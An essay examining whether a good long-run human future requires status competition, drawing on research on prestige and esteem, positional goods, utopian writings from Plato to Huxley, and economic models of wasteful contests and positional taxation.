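# Whether a Good Enough Future for Humanity Must Keep Status Competition and Zero-Sum Conflict

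## What would it mean for a good future to need rivalry?

Rivalry is the effort to do better than other people or to defeat them. It is found in work, politics, sport and scholarship. Some people think that striving for rank, and even real conflict, is part of what makes life worth living, while others think that most rivalry wastes effort and makes people miserable. This disagreement matters for describing a good long-run future for humanity because a society with enough wealth and good enough institutions might be able to give up much of today's rivalry, and would then have to decide whether to do so.

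Suppose everyone in a society is safe, healthy and well off, and nobody tries to outdo anybody else. People paint, prove theorems, play the cello and raise children, and many do these things superbly. A cellist practises to get the phrase right, without asking whether the cellist next door plays it better. Two friends play chess for the beauty of the combinations, and neither minds who wins. Nobody wants the biggest house on the street. Would this society lack anything that a good future needs?

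People answer differently, partly because the scenario leaves so much open. This society still has a best cellist, even if no one has worked out who it is, and students presumably still want lessons from that person. Only some people can live in the house overlooking the bay. Whether any of this counts as rivalry depends on how we define several words that people often use interchangeably.

### Standing in other people's eyes

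Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, relative to other people's, so if everyone's standing rose by the same amount, nobody's status would change. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two ways of gaining status. Dominance rests on force or the threat of force, while prestige is deference that people give freely, typically to someone whose skill or knowledge they value.

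Their explanation of prestige starts from learning. Natural selection favoured people who could identify successful individuals and copy them. Copying a skilled hunter well takes time at the hunter's side, so learners also evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with their chosen models, offering deference in exchange for access. Once many people do this, a newcomer who cannot yet judge hunting can see whom the others defer to and start by learning from them. On this account, the cello students in the imagined society would produce prestige even if none of them wished to stand above anyone else.

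In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Participants named the neighbours they considered prestigious, dominant, trustworthy or frightening. They then played economic games in which they could anonymously give to, take from or pay to punish neighbours whose identity they knew. People with more prestige had more friends, were trusted more, received more gifts, and were taken from and punished less. Dominant people also had more friends and received more gifts, but their neighbours feared and distrusted them and singled them out for taking and punishment. The researchers conclude that dominance did its holders more harm than good. In *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, Tracy and Witkower (2026) describe both prestige and dominance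 as effective ways to gain rank, though they acknowledge that others disagree. The two positions are compatible, because someone may gain rank through threats and still be worse off when neighbours can retaliate anonymously.

Prestige also doesn't always go to skilled people. In the experiment behind *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, prestige was a reliable sign of skill except when participants had very poor information about how well others were doing. In that case, several low-skilled participants gained considerable prestige. Anyone who defends the pursuit of prestige as a pursuit of excellence therefore needs to add the condition that people can tell who is skilled.

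Esteem is narrower than status. It means being thought well of, to some degree, for a particular quality or achievement, so a person may have plenty of it as a cook and none as a singer. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who have studied esteem most closely, describe a basic case in which one person does something and another sees it and spontaneously forms a favourable or unfavourable attitude (Brennan and Pettit 2004). Because the attitude is involuntary, people can choose to praise someone but can't simply decide to esteem them.

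In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit (2000) give a reason to doubt that even a kind society could esteem everyone highly. Some qualities are comparative by definition, such as above-average intelligence. Everyone could be honest or kind, but observers judge even these qualities against what is usual. A dog owner who doesn't clean up after their dog attracts far more disesteem where most owners do than where carelessness is common. Similarly, a householder who tidies the pavement wins admiration if nobody else does it. Esteem therefore becomes harder to earn as more people seek it, and in *The Economy of Esteem* Brennan and Pettit infer that rational people are bound to compete for it, even if only tacitly.

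The argument is weaker than it looks. By their own account, departures from the average explain esteem "in good part", so some esteem may depend on the quality itself. People in a thoroughly honest town might still admire one another's honesty, though less strongly than they would admire an honest neighbour in a town of cheats. The amount of esteem that doesn't depend on comparison determines how much people in the imagined society can enjoy without outdoing each other.

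Recognition, finally, means being treated by others as someone who counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* (2013) traces the modern idea to the break-up of the older notion of honour, which belonged to people as members of a group within a hierarchy. One part became equal respect for everyone capable of running their own life, and the other became esteem for achievement. The philosopher Stephen Darwall calls the corresponding attitudes "recognition respect" and "appraisal respect". Equal respect for one person takes nothing from anyone else. So even if the philosopher Charles Taylor was right to call recognition a "vital human need", it does not follow that anyone needs to be above anyone else.

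### Goods that not everyone can have

Economists have approached the question through the goods people compete for. Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly, and later writers have used it in different senses. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) reconstructs Hirsch's own sense as a scarce good whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Old Master paintings are the clearest example. Hirsch's others include beautiful landscapes, leadership posts and undiscovered holiday spots. Access to such goods depends on how a person ranks against others in something else, usually income or, for jobs, qualifications. When too many people want a positional good, it may become crowded, its price may rise as at an auction, or the requirements for getting it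 may increase, as when employers start to demand a doctorate for a post that used to require a first degree.

Philosophers now mostly use the term in the sense Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave it. *More on Positional Goods*, a blog post by Brighouse writing as Harry (2004), summarises positional goods as those whose absolute value to their possessors depends on the possessors' place in the distribution of the good. Education is the standard example, because a degree gives its holder less of an advantage when everyone has one. A beach house is positional in Hirsch's sense because nobody can make more coastline, and in Brighouse and Swift's sense because it is worth less to its owner once all the owner's friends have one too. Most such goods also have some value that doesn't depend on comparison, since a roof keeps out the rain whatever the neighbours have built.

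Tyssedal draws from Hirsch the point that fixed supply can produce competition even among people who care nothing for status. So even if people in the imagined society never compared themselves with one another, they could still compete for positional goods whose value doesn't come from comparison. Suppose ten people want three attractive jobs, and the three with the most education get them. Cutting everyone's schooling to the same level wouldn't create a fourth job, so the employer would have to choose by some other rule.

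Still, the ten need not be rivals. If the employer drew lots, seven would go without, but nobody would have tried to beat anybody else. The three chosen might also do the jobs badly. Scarcity guarantees that some people miss out, but whether they compete depends on how their society distributes what is scarce.

### Who loses, and how much

Hirsch described competition for positional goods as a zero-sum game, in which the winners' gains exactly equal the losers' losses, and many later authors have done the same. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, argues that this is hardly ever true once "positional" refers to a good's value to its owner. Suppose Ana and Ben both stand for the leadership of their party, and Ana wins. If leading the party was Ana's lifelong dream while Ben was lukewarm, her gain is larger than his loss. In other contests, the loss may be larger. Gains and losses can also be unequal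 when we set feelings aside and count only what people can actually get. For example, a slightly grander house brings its owner a little prestige, but widespread competition for bigger houses may push up prices until poorer residents have to leave the district.

The best case for the label "zero-sum" is status considered by itself, as a fixed total in which one person's larger share means a smaller share for someone else. Drissen accepts that pure status could be zero-sum in theory, but replies that in practice it always comes with something else, such as a job, a car or a house, which brings further gains and losses. Drissen therefore prefers to call positional competitions "win-lose", meaning that one side can gain only if another loses, whatever the amounts. Tyssedal, arguing from Hirsch's side, adds a smaller correction that where supply is only nearly fixed, a suburb can sometimes take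 a few more houses at nobody's expense.

Calling a contest win-lose rather than zero-sum changes how it should be judged ethically. A utilitarian, who cares only about total welfare, must be indifferent to a zero-sum contest because the total doesn't change. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, must object to every zero-sum contest that the better off win. In a win-lose contest, the gain and the loss can differ in size, so both have to compare the amounts. For a prioritarian who counts losses to the worse off double, a gain of 5 to the better off outweighs a loss of 1 to the worse off (5 − 2 = 3), but not a loss of 5 (5 − 10 = −5).

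The table below compares three contests between A and B: a bet, a race, and a competition for a surgeon's post. The numbers are invented and measure gains and losses relative to a world without the contest. A wins each time and takes 5 units from B, as money in the bet and as standing in the other two. In the race, each side also spends 3 units of effort that produces nothing else. In the competition for the surgeon's post, each side spends the same effort, but it builds skill worth 10 units to patients.

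| Contest | A, who wins | B, who loses | Onlookers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bet | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| A race in which both waste effort | +2 | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| A contest for surgeons' posts | +2 | −8 | +10 | +4 |

All of these are win-lose between A and B, but only the bet is zero-sum. In the race, both sides can have good reason to enter. Suppose they are evenly matched. If both stay out, each ends at 0. If only one enters, it spends 3 units of effort, takes the higher rank and ends at +2, while the other drops to −5. If both enter, each has an even chance of +2 or −8, an average of −3. Entering is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does, since +2 beats 0 and −3 beats −5, but both would be better off if neither entered.

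The example also shows a limit of Drissen's account, on which positional competition leaves no room to make one person better off without making another worse off. This is true of the prize but not of the race as a whole, because if both sides cut their effort from 3 units to 1, A still wins and each ends up 2 units better off. How much effort real contests waste in this way is an empirical question. In the surgeons' case, the total is positive, but B is exactly as badly off as in the race. The benefit goes to patients, who might have got it in some other way.

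### Four claims about three things

The claim that a good future must keep rivalry could mean any of four things. One is that rivalry is unavoidable, which is roughly what Brennan and Pettit hold about the tacit competition for esteem. If they are right, a society can choose the forms that competition takes but cannot eliminate it. This would not show that the competition is valuable, since bad things can also be unavoidable.

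A more common defence is that rivalry is useful, as the contest for surgeons' posts is useful to patients. The sociologist Lewis Coser similarly argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that conflict, in a society that tolerates it, helps people adjust norms and power relations that no longer suit them. Such defences work only if rivalry or conflict has no substitute. If patients could have equally good surgeons without the contest, the contest would lose its justification.

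The claim that rivalry is part of what makes a life good does not have this weakness. On this view, competing or winning is part of a good life in the way that friendship is, and a machine that supplied everything competition usually produces would not make up for the absence of competition. This is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because listing the benefits of rivalry cannot show that rivalry itself is part of a good life.

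Someone could also think rivalry worthless and still hold that a free society must allow it because people want it. The difficulty is that some of these wishes are what the philosopher Rachel Fredericks calls exclusionary. If one person's wish to be the sole champion comes true, nobody else's can. The argument also supports only permitting rivalry, so a society whose members had all lost interest in championships would have no obligation to provide them.

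These claims can be about ranking, contests or conflict, which are different things. Ranking means only that some people stand higher than others. It can exist without a contest, as in a Fijian society Tracy and Witkower mention, where family and gender completely determine a person's status. A contest can also involve hardly any ranking, as when friends play cards and forget the score by morning. Conflict is rivalry in which the parties try to defeat or harm one another over something that matters outside the contest, such as wages, territory or control of the state.

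Coser also distinguished two kinds of conflict, which helps in judging what a society could drop. People fight some conflicts to get a definite result, and will switch to another means if it works better, so arbitration may replace a strike. They fight others to release tension, and then almost any suitable opponent will do. A better procedure will do little to prevent this second kind. Coser suspected that rigid societies, which block the open expression of grievances, produce more of it.

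Evidence about ranking, contests or harmful conflict seldom applies to the other two. For example, it would be a mistake to infer from people's love of tennis that they need war, or to oppose tennis because war is horrific.

### What "needs" requires

The claim that a good enough future needs rivalry means that every possible future that is good enough contains rivalry. A single possible future that is good enough and has no rivalry would refute it. The claim that a good enough future may contain rivalry is far weaker, because it requires only one acceptable future with, say, a chess league in it. A person can consistently reject the first claim and accept the second.

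A "good enough" future reaches some high threshold of value without having to be the best possible. Even if contests add something to life and the best future would be full of them, a future without them might still reach the threshold because of everything else it contained. Anyone who claims that a good enough future needs contests must therefore show that the loss would be too large for anything else to make up for.

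Whether the strong claim is true also depends on which futures count as possible. If only futures for people with present-day psychology count, and such people cannot help competing, then the claim is trivially true, because every future, good or bad, includes rivalry. If futures for beings redesigned to feel no envy and no wish to win also count, counterexamples are easy to construct, but a critic may fairly ask whether such a future would still be humanity's.

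Anyone who offers the society of contented cellists as a counterexample also has to show that it would be good, because merely supposing so assumes the answer. They have to explain who gets the house above the bay and by what rule, how students find the best teacher, whether admiration still means anything when everyone plays well, and what happens to the child who turns out to want to win.

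## Why have designers of ideal societies tried to remove rivalry?

Writers have been designing societies with less rivalry for more than two thousand years. Plato feared that rulers who competed for wealth would turn on the people they ruled, so he denied them private wealth. Thomas More thought that pride makes people enjoy the poverty of others, and he imagined a society where marks of rank looked ridiculous. The psychologist B. F. Skinner objected that an honour for one person is unfair to equally deserving people who get none, and he proposed training people not to want to be singled out. In *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley imagined life in a society where such training worked almost perfectly.

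### Taking away the prizes

In Plato's *Republic*, a class of guardians rules and defends the ideal city. Because the guardians are stronger than everyone else, they might turn on the citizens, as badly trained sheepdogs turn on sheep. Plato relies mainly on education to prevent this, but he also forbids the guardians to own anything beyond necessities. They eat together, on rations that leave no surplus at the end of the year, and anyone may walk into their houses and storerooms. They may not touch gold or silver, or be under the same roof as either. Plato argues that guardians who owned land and money would spend their lives plotting against the other citizens and being plotted against.

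The guardians also share partners and children, and no parent knows which child is theirs. Plato thinks that nothing harms a city more than division, which begins when some citizens grieve at what others celebrate. He wants the guardians to feel one another's losses as a whole person feels the pain of a hurt finger. A guardian who might be anyone's brother or daughter has no family to advance at other people's expense. Plato expects that guardians will then stop taking all they can for their separate houses and quarrelling over who owns what.

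This unity depends on deception. The rulers want the best men and women to have the most children, so they secretly rig the lottery that assigns partners, and the losers blame chance. Officials take babies from their mothers and secretly dispose of those with defects or inferior parents, possibly by leaving them to die. Citizens also learn a myth in which a god mixed gold into the rulers, silver into their helpers, and iron or brass into farmers and craftsmen.

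Even so, Plato keeps a good deal of rivalry. Farmers and craftsmen may still handle gold. Future rulers must pass competitive tests from childhood, and young men who excel in war win honours and prizes, including more chances to sleep with women. Plato mainly wants to prevent conflict among the people who hold the weapons.

In *Utopia* (1516), More abolished money and private property for everyone. His fictional traveller, Raphael, says that fear of want makes all animals greedy, and the Utopians remove that fear by keeping their public stores full. But people also have pride, which Raphael calls the "plague of human nature". In his view, proud people measure their happiness by others' misery, so no amount of plenty will satisfy them.

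The Utopians deal with pride by making displays of wealth pointless. They all wear the same plain clothes. Their houses are nearly identical, and they exchange them by lot every ten years, so chance decides who gets the best location. They make chamber pots and slaves' chains out of gold and give pearls to small children. When three foreign ambassadors arrive in cloth of gold, the crowd greets their plainest servants with respect and takes the ambassadors for slaves.

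As More's joke rightly suggests, status depends on other people's opinions, so displaying wealth works only on people who admire wealth. A society that admires something else can save the effort. But gold still marks the lowest rank in Utopia, and the Utopians despise it partly because they see it on slaves. They also treat it this way so that they can keep a reserve for hiring foreign soldiers without anyone growing too fond of it.

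In exchange, the Utopians live under close supervision. They need a passport to leave their own city, and anyone caught without one a second time is enslaved. They have no taverns, and everyone lives "in full view" so that nobody wastes their leisure. Discussing affairs of state outside the official assemblies is punishable by death. Anyone who seeks public office loses all chance of getting it, yet the Utopians put up statues of people who served the country well, to encourage others to copy them. More prevents people from gaining status through wealth or ambition but still lets them earn esteem through service.

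### Taking away the wish to win

In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), about a thousand people live in a rural American community run on behavioural psychology, the study of how consequences such as rewards shape what people do. Its founder, Frazier, says that fame comes at the expense of people who did equally good work and got no credit. The community therefore gives no honours, and its code forbids members to thank one another personally, since everyone benefits from everyone's work. Members may still play tennis and chess, where Frazier thinks exercising skill matters as much as the result.

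These rules are easier to follow because the community trains children from an early age. Hungry children, for example, have to stand in front of their soup for several minutes before eating. Frazier claims that a graded series of such exercises leaves the children almost free of envy. Six Planners run the community and choose their own successors, and the members have no vote. When a visitor notices that Frazier himself is vain and eager for credit, he replies that he isn't a product of Walden Two.

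Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) takes the shaping of people much further. The literary scholar John Farrell's *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (2023) describes how the World State grows its citizens in bottles and gives each caste the level of intelligence at which it will enjoy its work. Conditioning and a drug called soma deal with any remaining discontent. People in this society hardly strive at all, yet they are ranked in an extreme and permanent way, so ending rivalry need not make people more equal. Mustapha Mond, one of the state's Controllers, defends the castes by describing an experiment in which the state settled Cyprus entirely with Alphas, the top caste, who were fighting a civil war within six years. Huxley invented the experiment, so it is evidence only of what he feared.

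Huxley wants readers to notice what the citizens have lost. Helmholtz Watson, who writes slogans for the state, has a gift for language but nothing worth writing about. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside the World State reading Shakespeare. When Mond defends comfort, John demands God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin, and accepts that hunger and disease come with them.

John's list doesn't include rank. He wants to do something noble to deserve the woman he loves, which is a wish for esteem, but he doesn't ask to stand above anyone. Bernard Marx, who is eight centimetres too short for his caste, is the character who cares about rank, and Huxley makes him boastful, jealous and cowardly. A society could give John poetry and freedom without holding contests for status, although free people might start some. The novel is a much better argument against conditioning and censorship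 than against a life without rivalry.

The novelist George Orwell thought Huxley had left out a different motive, the hunger for power. In *Freedom and Happiness*, a 1946 review of Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, Orwell complained that Huxley's rulers lack this hunger and so have no strong reason to keep ruling. He doubted that such a society could last. Mond does have a reason, since he gave up science to look after other people's happiness, but the World State would always need more rulers like him.

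### Farrell's two problems

In *The Utopian Dilemma in the Western Political Imagination* (2023), Farrell calls finding such rulers the "political problem" of utopia. A society designed to correct human weakness needs designers who don't share that weakness. It also needs a whole class of good administrators in every generation, so one wise founder isn't enough. Farrell observes that no such class has appeared and that reformers in power have too often become a new exploiting elite.

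The problem is especially difficult for anyone who wants to end rivalry, because someone has to rig Plato's lots, issue More's passports and choose Skinner's Planners, and people have reason to compete for posts with that much power over others. But some devices need much less control than others. A town can exchange houses by an honest public lottery with hardly any official discretion, whereas Plato's breeding scheme requires rulers who lie skilfully and never get caught. The political problem is therefore a strong objection to remaking people but only a weak one to changing how a society distributes a few scarce goods.

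Farrell's "ethical problem" is whether people would want an ideal society even if its designers were wise and honest. The utopian view of happiness is that food, leisure and company are good in themselves, however much of them other people have. On what Farrell calls the heroic view, after the warriors of Homer's *Iliad*, people want fame, respect and social position above all other goods, along with the freedom to struggle for them. Happiness then consists in ranking above other people, so not everyone can have it. Farrell quotes Montesquieu's remark that being happy would be easy if people didn't want to be happier than everyone else.

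Utopians see heroic society as cruel and absurd, because the rich pile up things they can't enjoy while other people lack necessities. Defenders of heroism think it is beneath human dignity to be reliably handed the ingredients of happiness. Shakespeare's King Lear makes this complaint when his daughters ask why he needs his knights. He answers that if people may have only what they strictly need, a human life is worth no more than an animal's.

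Farrell doesn't endorse the heroic view as a morality, but finds it hard to dismiss as psychology. Hundreds of millions of people now have better medicine, food and transport than Napoleon had, but they compare themselves with their neighbours, and many are dissatisfied. Farrell suggests that the dilemma may be another name for politics, and doubts that anyone can solve it, since fairness and dignity both matter.

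Plato and More both anticipated the ethical problem. In the *Republic*, Adeimantus objects that the guardians control the city but get no enjoyment from it. Socrates replies that he is aiming at the happiness of the whole city. That might justify asking the guardians to make a sacrifice, but it doesn't show that they would like the life. At the end of *Utopia*, More appears as a character and raises a similar objection, that living without money would destroy the magnificence and splendour that most people think a nation should have.

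The dilemma is less severe than Farrell suggests, because "dignity" covers several different wishes. Lear wants respect, and he also wants people to treat him as a king. Equal recognition could satisfy the first wish but not the second. In a modern example, Farrell explains the refusal to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic as a demand for the freedom to say no. People can want that freedom without wanting to be above anyone. Only the wish for superiority inherently conflicts with equality, and Farrell's literary evidence can't show how much of the heroic view consists of that wish.

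The strength of a desire also doesn't prove that acting on it makes life better. In the race, for example, both sides waste effort. Farrell also studies Western books about secular, centrally planned states and sets aside monasteries and the Shakers, an American Christian sect. People in those communities actually tried to live by different values, so their experience could be better evidence than novels of whether people can give up rivalry.

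### Dull stories and dull lives

Farrell also presents an argument that people don't want utopia, if what grips their imagination shows what they want from life. Their stories dwell on violence, passion and struggle, while novels about happy societies are usually tedious.

Enjoying stories about conflict doesn't show that people want conflict in their lives. Readers of murder mysteries don't want anyone to murder their neighbours. A simpler explanation for why utopias make dull stories is that a plot needs problems, and a society that works well has few of them. Many utopias are also written as guided tours, in which a resident or traveller explains the institutions at length, and this would be dull even if the society were at war. Even if a good life needed trouble, the trouble wouldn't have to come from rivals, since in a good story it can also come from an illness, a storm or a difficult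 proof.

Farrell is more convincing in pointing out that people with free time often divide into teams and imitate war. Playing, unlike reading, is something they choose to do with their own lives. But they choose games with rules and a definite end, which suggests they like contests rather than conflict.

Writing in the weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), Orwell said that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't even imagine it, except by contrast. In his examples, the Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* enjoy their Christmas dinner because they seldom have enough to eat, and overworked people imagined heaven as endless rest. He compared the creators of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. If he was right, permanent comfort might be disappointing to live in as well as to read about.

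But the Cratchits enjoy the contrast between a good day and their ordinary days, and they don't need to eat better than the family next door to enjoy it. Seasons, hard work and long absences from home could provide such contrasts in a society without rivalry. The man with toothache is also right to want a dentist, even if he is wrong about what happiness is. Orwell was hardly defending rivalry, since he agreed that everyone wants to abolish war, poverty and disease, and concluded that socialists should aim at brotherhood, a world in which people love one another "instead of swindling and murdering one another".

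Orwell also made a more troubling political point, that fascism drew some of its strength from the wish to escape a world that was too rational and too comfortable. Farrell, in *George Orwell's Dystopian Socialism*, quotes his remark that Hitler understood that people want struggle and self-sacrifice "at least intermittently", as well as comfort and safety. A peaceful society that ignored this wish might be good to live in and still fall to a leader who offered its citizens a cause. It would need to give them something demanding to do, but that needn't involve enemies. More's Utopians had one modest outlet in the competition between streets to grow the best gardens, and Raphael thought nothing in the town was more useful or pleasant than these gardens.

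## How much does competition for rank waste?

Plato and More feared that rivals might harm one another. Economists object that rivalry is wasteful, because people spend time and money trying to overtake each other and most end up where they started.

The American economist Thorstein Veblen made the complaint that competition for rank is wasteful famous in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He thought that people in societies with private property win esteem by showing that they are rich, which they do by buying things they plainly don't need. He called this "conspicuous consumption". One of his examples is a hand-wrought silver spoon that costs about a hundred times as much as an aluminium one and works no better. Buying it shows that the owner has money to spare. Because esteem depends on how much people can spare compared with others, Veblen doubted that any general rise in wealth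 would satisfy the desire for it. He called such spending waste because it doesn't improve human well-being on the whole, though he granted that individual buyers get what they want.

Fred Hirsch compared competition for rank to a crowd standing on tiptoe. Nobody sees any better when everyone does it, but each person has a good reason to, because anyone who stays flat-footed sees only backs. This comparison suggests that all the effort is wasted. A simple model of a contest gives a more exact answer.

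### Nine units for one chance in ten

Suppose n equally able rivals compete for a prize that each values at V. Each decides how much effort to spend, measured in the same units as the prize, and nobody gets any effort back. A rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, as in a raffle where people can buy as many tickets as they like. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

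A rival who spends x, while the others together spend Y, gains on average

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises the expected prize by VY/(x + Y)². Spending more pays as long as that increase is greater than 1, so the rival stops where

VY/(x + Y)² = 1.

Because the rivals are alike, they all spend the same amount in equilibrium, the state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own effort. The others' total, Y, is then (n − 1)x, and the total for everyone is nx. Putting these into the equation gives

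x = (n − 1)V/n².

When ten rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 9, so together they use up 90. Each has a one in ten chance of winning, which is worth 10, so each gains only 1 on average.

None of the ten rivals is making a mistake, because when the other nine spend 9 each, spending 8 or 10 does slightly worse than spending 9. As in the race between A and B, they would still all gain from holding back together. If they agreed to spend 1 each, each would gain 9 on average. But the agreement would need someone to enforce it, because a rival who cheated by spending 21 would have a 70% chance of winning and an average gain of 49.

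The loss grows with the number of rivals. Two rivals use up half the prize's value, and a hundred use up 99%. The loss shrinks when luck matters more. For a prize worth 100, ten rivals spend 4.5 each instead of 9 if their chances depend on the square root of effort. The loss also shrinks when rivals value the prize differently. If it is worth 100 to one person and 25 to another, they spend 16 and 4, for a total of 20. Two people who both valued it at the average, 62.5, would spend about 31 in total. The unequal pair spends less because the person who values the prize less makes little effort, so the other doesn't need to try as hard. The amount wasted therefore varies from contest to contest, and whoever runs a contest can change it by changing the rules.

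### Where the effort goes

The rivals lose those 90 units, but other people may gain from them. If the ten bribe a judge, the judge keeps the money, and if they practise surgery, patients benefit. Suppose each unit of effort brings outsiders b units of benefit. Compared with awarding the prize by lottery, the rivals lose 90 units and outsiders gain 90b, so the contest does more good than harm only if b is greater than 1. When b is one half, outsiders gain 45, half of what the rivals lose. A contest can also improve on a lottery by finding the person who would make the best use of the prize. The model leaves this out because it assumes that all the rivals are equally able.

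The best-known reply to the charge of waste is that some status games benefit outsiders, as Congleton argued in *Efficient status seeking* (1989). In an approving summary of the article, the writer Rob Henderson contrasts climbers racing up the highest peaks, who do little for anyone else, with scientists competing for prestige, who produce knowledge. Congleton also expected wasteful games to become less common over time. Outsiders have a reason to suppress games that hurt them, as they did with duelling. The players themselves often prefer a game that offers something besides rank, such as a charity ball, where guests can show off while raising money. Governments can help by giving prizes and grants for work that the public values. *Social status and economic performance* (1998), a survey of economic research, adds that honours may be needed as well as pay because markets reward some useful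 activities poorly, such as basic research.

Congleton is right that contests differ in this way, but a benefit to outsiders doesn't show that a contest justifies the resources it uses. When ten laboratories race to the same discovery, the public gets one result, perhaps a little sooner, for ten laboratories' work. The drift towards useful games is also weakest in the largest games. Congleton separates contests within small groups, such as climbers or chemists, from contests in which a whole society ranks its members, for example by wealth or religious zeal. A climber can give up climbing, but someone who refuses to dress for success may lose income as well as status, so people can keep playing a game that most of them privately resent.

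Laws that protect property help determine whether people seek status through useful work or theft. Amegashie (2024), in *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society*, modelled people who can gain wealth, and therefore status, by producing things or by grabbing what others produce, for instance through fraud or embezzlement. Part of what each person makes is secure, and the rest goes into a pool that people divide in proportion to the effort they put into grabbing. When time spent grabbing comes out of time spent producing, a stronger desire for status leads people to grab more and produce less if property is very insecure and many people are grabbing. If property is very secure, it leads them to grab less.

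### Bigger houses on the same street

Since Hirsch, the economist Robert Frank has done much to turn the complaint about waste into a case for policy. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, gives the example of a job interview. If some candidates arrive in expensive tailored suits, the others look shabbier by comparison. They then buy better suits too, which leaves everyone's chance of getting the job the same as before. Frank calls the harm that the first buyers do to the other candidates a positional externality. An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that reaches the neighbours.

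Caring about rank isn't enough to start such a race. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. He reports that most people take the smaller house, but that most choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. Frank infers that relative position matters more to people in housing than in leisure.

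Position in housing matters more than position in leisure, so each person has a reason to trade leisure for space. Someone who works longer hours to buy a larger house moves up in housing rank but down in leisure rank. If both ranks mattered equally, the fall would cancel the rise, and nobody would have a reason to work longer for the sake of rank. When everyone makes this trade, the ranking of houses stays the same and everyone has less free time. Frank compares this to an arms race in which two countries each buy more weapons and end up no safer.

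Frank thinks the race also spreads down the income scale. When the richest families build larger houses, the families just below them start to regard a larger house as normal and build one too, which raises the standard for the next group down. He calls this an expenditure cascade. He notes that the median new house in the United States grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the growth he would expect from the rise in the median earner's income. Even families who feel no envy have a reason to join in, because American schools get much of their money from local property taxes, and parents who fall behind on housing may have to send their children to a worse school.

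Frank's account could explain why houses grew, but so could other factors, such as easier mortgages. *Leapfrogging over the Joneses* (2020) points out that the studies linking inequality to consumption had not separated spending that affects status from spending that doesn't. An experiment by Obst (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of competition for rank. Participants chose between a higher income and shorter working hours. When a higher income would improve their standing, 47% chose it. When they were choosing for themselves and all their peers, so that nobody could get ahead, 36% did. The difference of 11 percentage points is sizeable, but most of the people who chose the higher income would apparently have chosen it even without a gain in rank.

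### What happens when everyone gets richer

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) gives reasons to doubt that growth eases competition for rank by giving everyone more to spend. In its model, each person divides an income between a visible good, such as a car, and everything else. People enjoy both, and they also care about their rank in the visible good. In equilibrium, richer people buy more of it, so everyone's rank in cars is the same as their rank in income. Nobody gains rank, but each person spends more on cars than they would if everyone could agree to hold back.

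Hopkins and Kornienko then compared a poorer society with a richer one. In the richer society, almost everyone spends more on the visible good, and people are worse off at each level of income. For example, a teacher who earns 50,000 in the poorer society is better off than a teacher who earns 50,000 in the richer one, where the same salary ranks lower. This does not mean that growth makes everybody worse off, because the comparison does not directly cover a teacher whose salary rises along with everyone else's.

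That requires comparing people at the same rank, as Hopkins and Kornienko (2009) did in *Status, affluence, and inequality*. They found that everyone gains if all incomes rise and the gaps between them don't shrink. If the incomes of the poorest rise, the poorest gain, but people in the middle can lose even when their own incomes have gone up, because closer incomes make the competition fiercer. When neighbours earn nearly the same, a little extra spending moves a person past many of them. When incomes are far apart, overtaking the next person costs too much to be worth trying. The two rivals who valued a prize at 100 and 25 held back for a similar reason. The 2004 model likewise implies that the poor are worse off in a more equal society than people with the same income in a less equal one. Evening out incomes could therefore make the competition worse if people remained just as keen on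 having the best car.

This conclusion depends on people caring only about rank. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins (2021) considered people who care about distance, meaning how far their consumption is behind or ahead of others'. The effect of inequality can then reverse. When the rich get richer, the middle classes may spend more on show and end up worse off, even though their incomes haven't changed. This is Frank's cascade. The earlier rank models can't produce it, because in them people feel pressure only from those below. Hopkins cites studies in which spending by the rich did affect what others spent, which is evidence against the pure rank model.

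Hopkins also found that who gains from limiting competition depends on how people feel about those below them. If people enjoy being ahead, everyone wastes effort, and a planner can make everyone better off by restraining them all. If they dislike being behind but also feel uneasy about being ahead, restraint can leave the rich worse off, because the rich harm others by competing but aren't harmed in turn. The image of a crowd on tiptoe doesn't fit this case, because everyone in a crowd has their view blocked by someone else.

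### Taxing the race

Frank proposes taxing positional spending like pollution. The contest with ten rivals shows why this could cost so little. If the government charges one unit of tax for each unit of effort, effort costs twice as much, so each rival spends 4.5 units on effort instead of 9 and pays 4.5 in tax. Each rival still spends 9 in total and has one chance in ten of winning, but 45 units that the contest would have used up now go to the treasury.

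Frank proposes a progressive consumption tax. Each household would pay tax on its annual spending, calculated as income minus savings, at rates that rise with the amount. According to a blog post by the tax scholar Daniel Shaviro, Frank would start the tax at very high levels of total spending rather than tax specific luxuries, because he thinks nobody could draw up a list of them. Shaviro (2016) adds that the tax could be added to the existing income tax. Frank answers the objection that the tax panders to envy by saying that a charge on effluent doesn't endorse pollution. He also accepts John Stuart Mill's rule that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, and argues that many positional externalities meet it because the harm they do is tangible, such as a place in a worse school.

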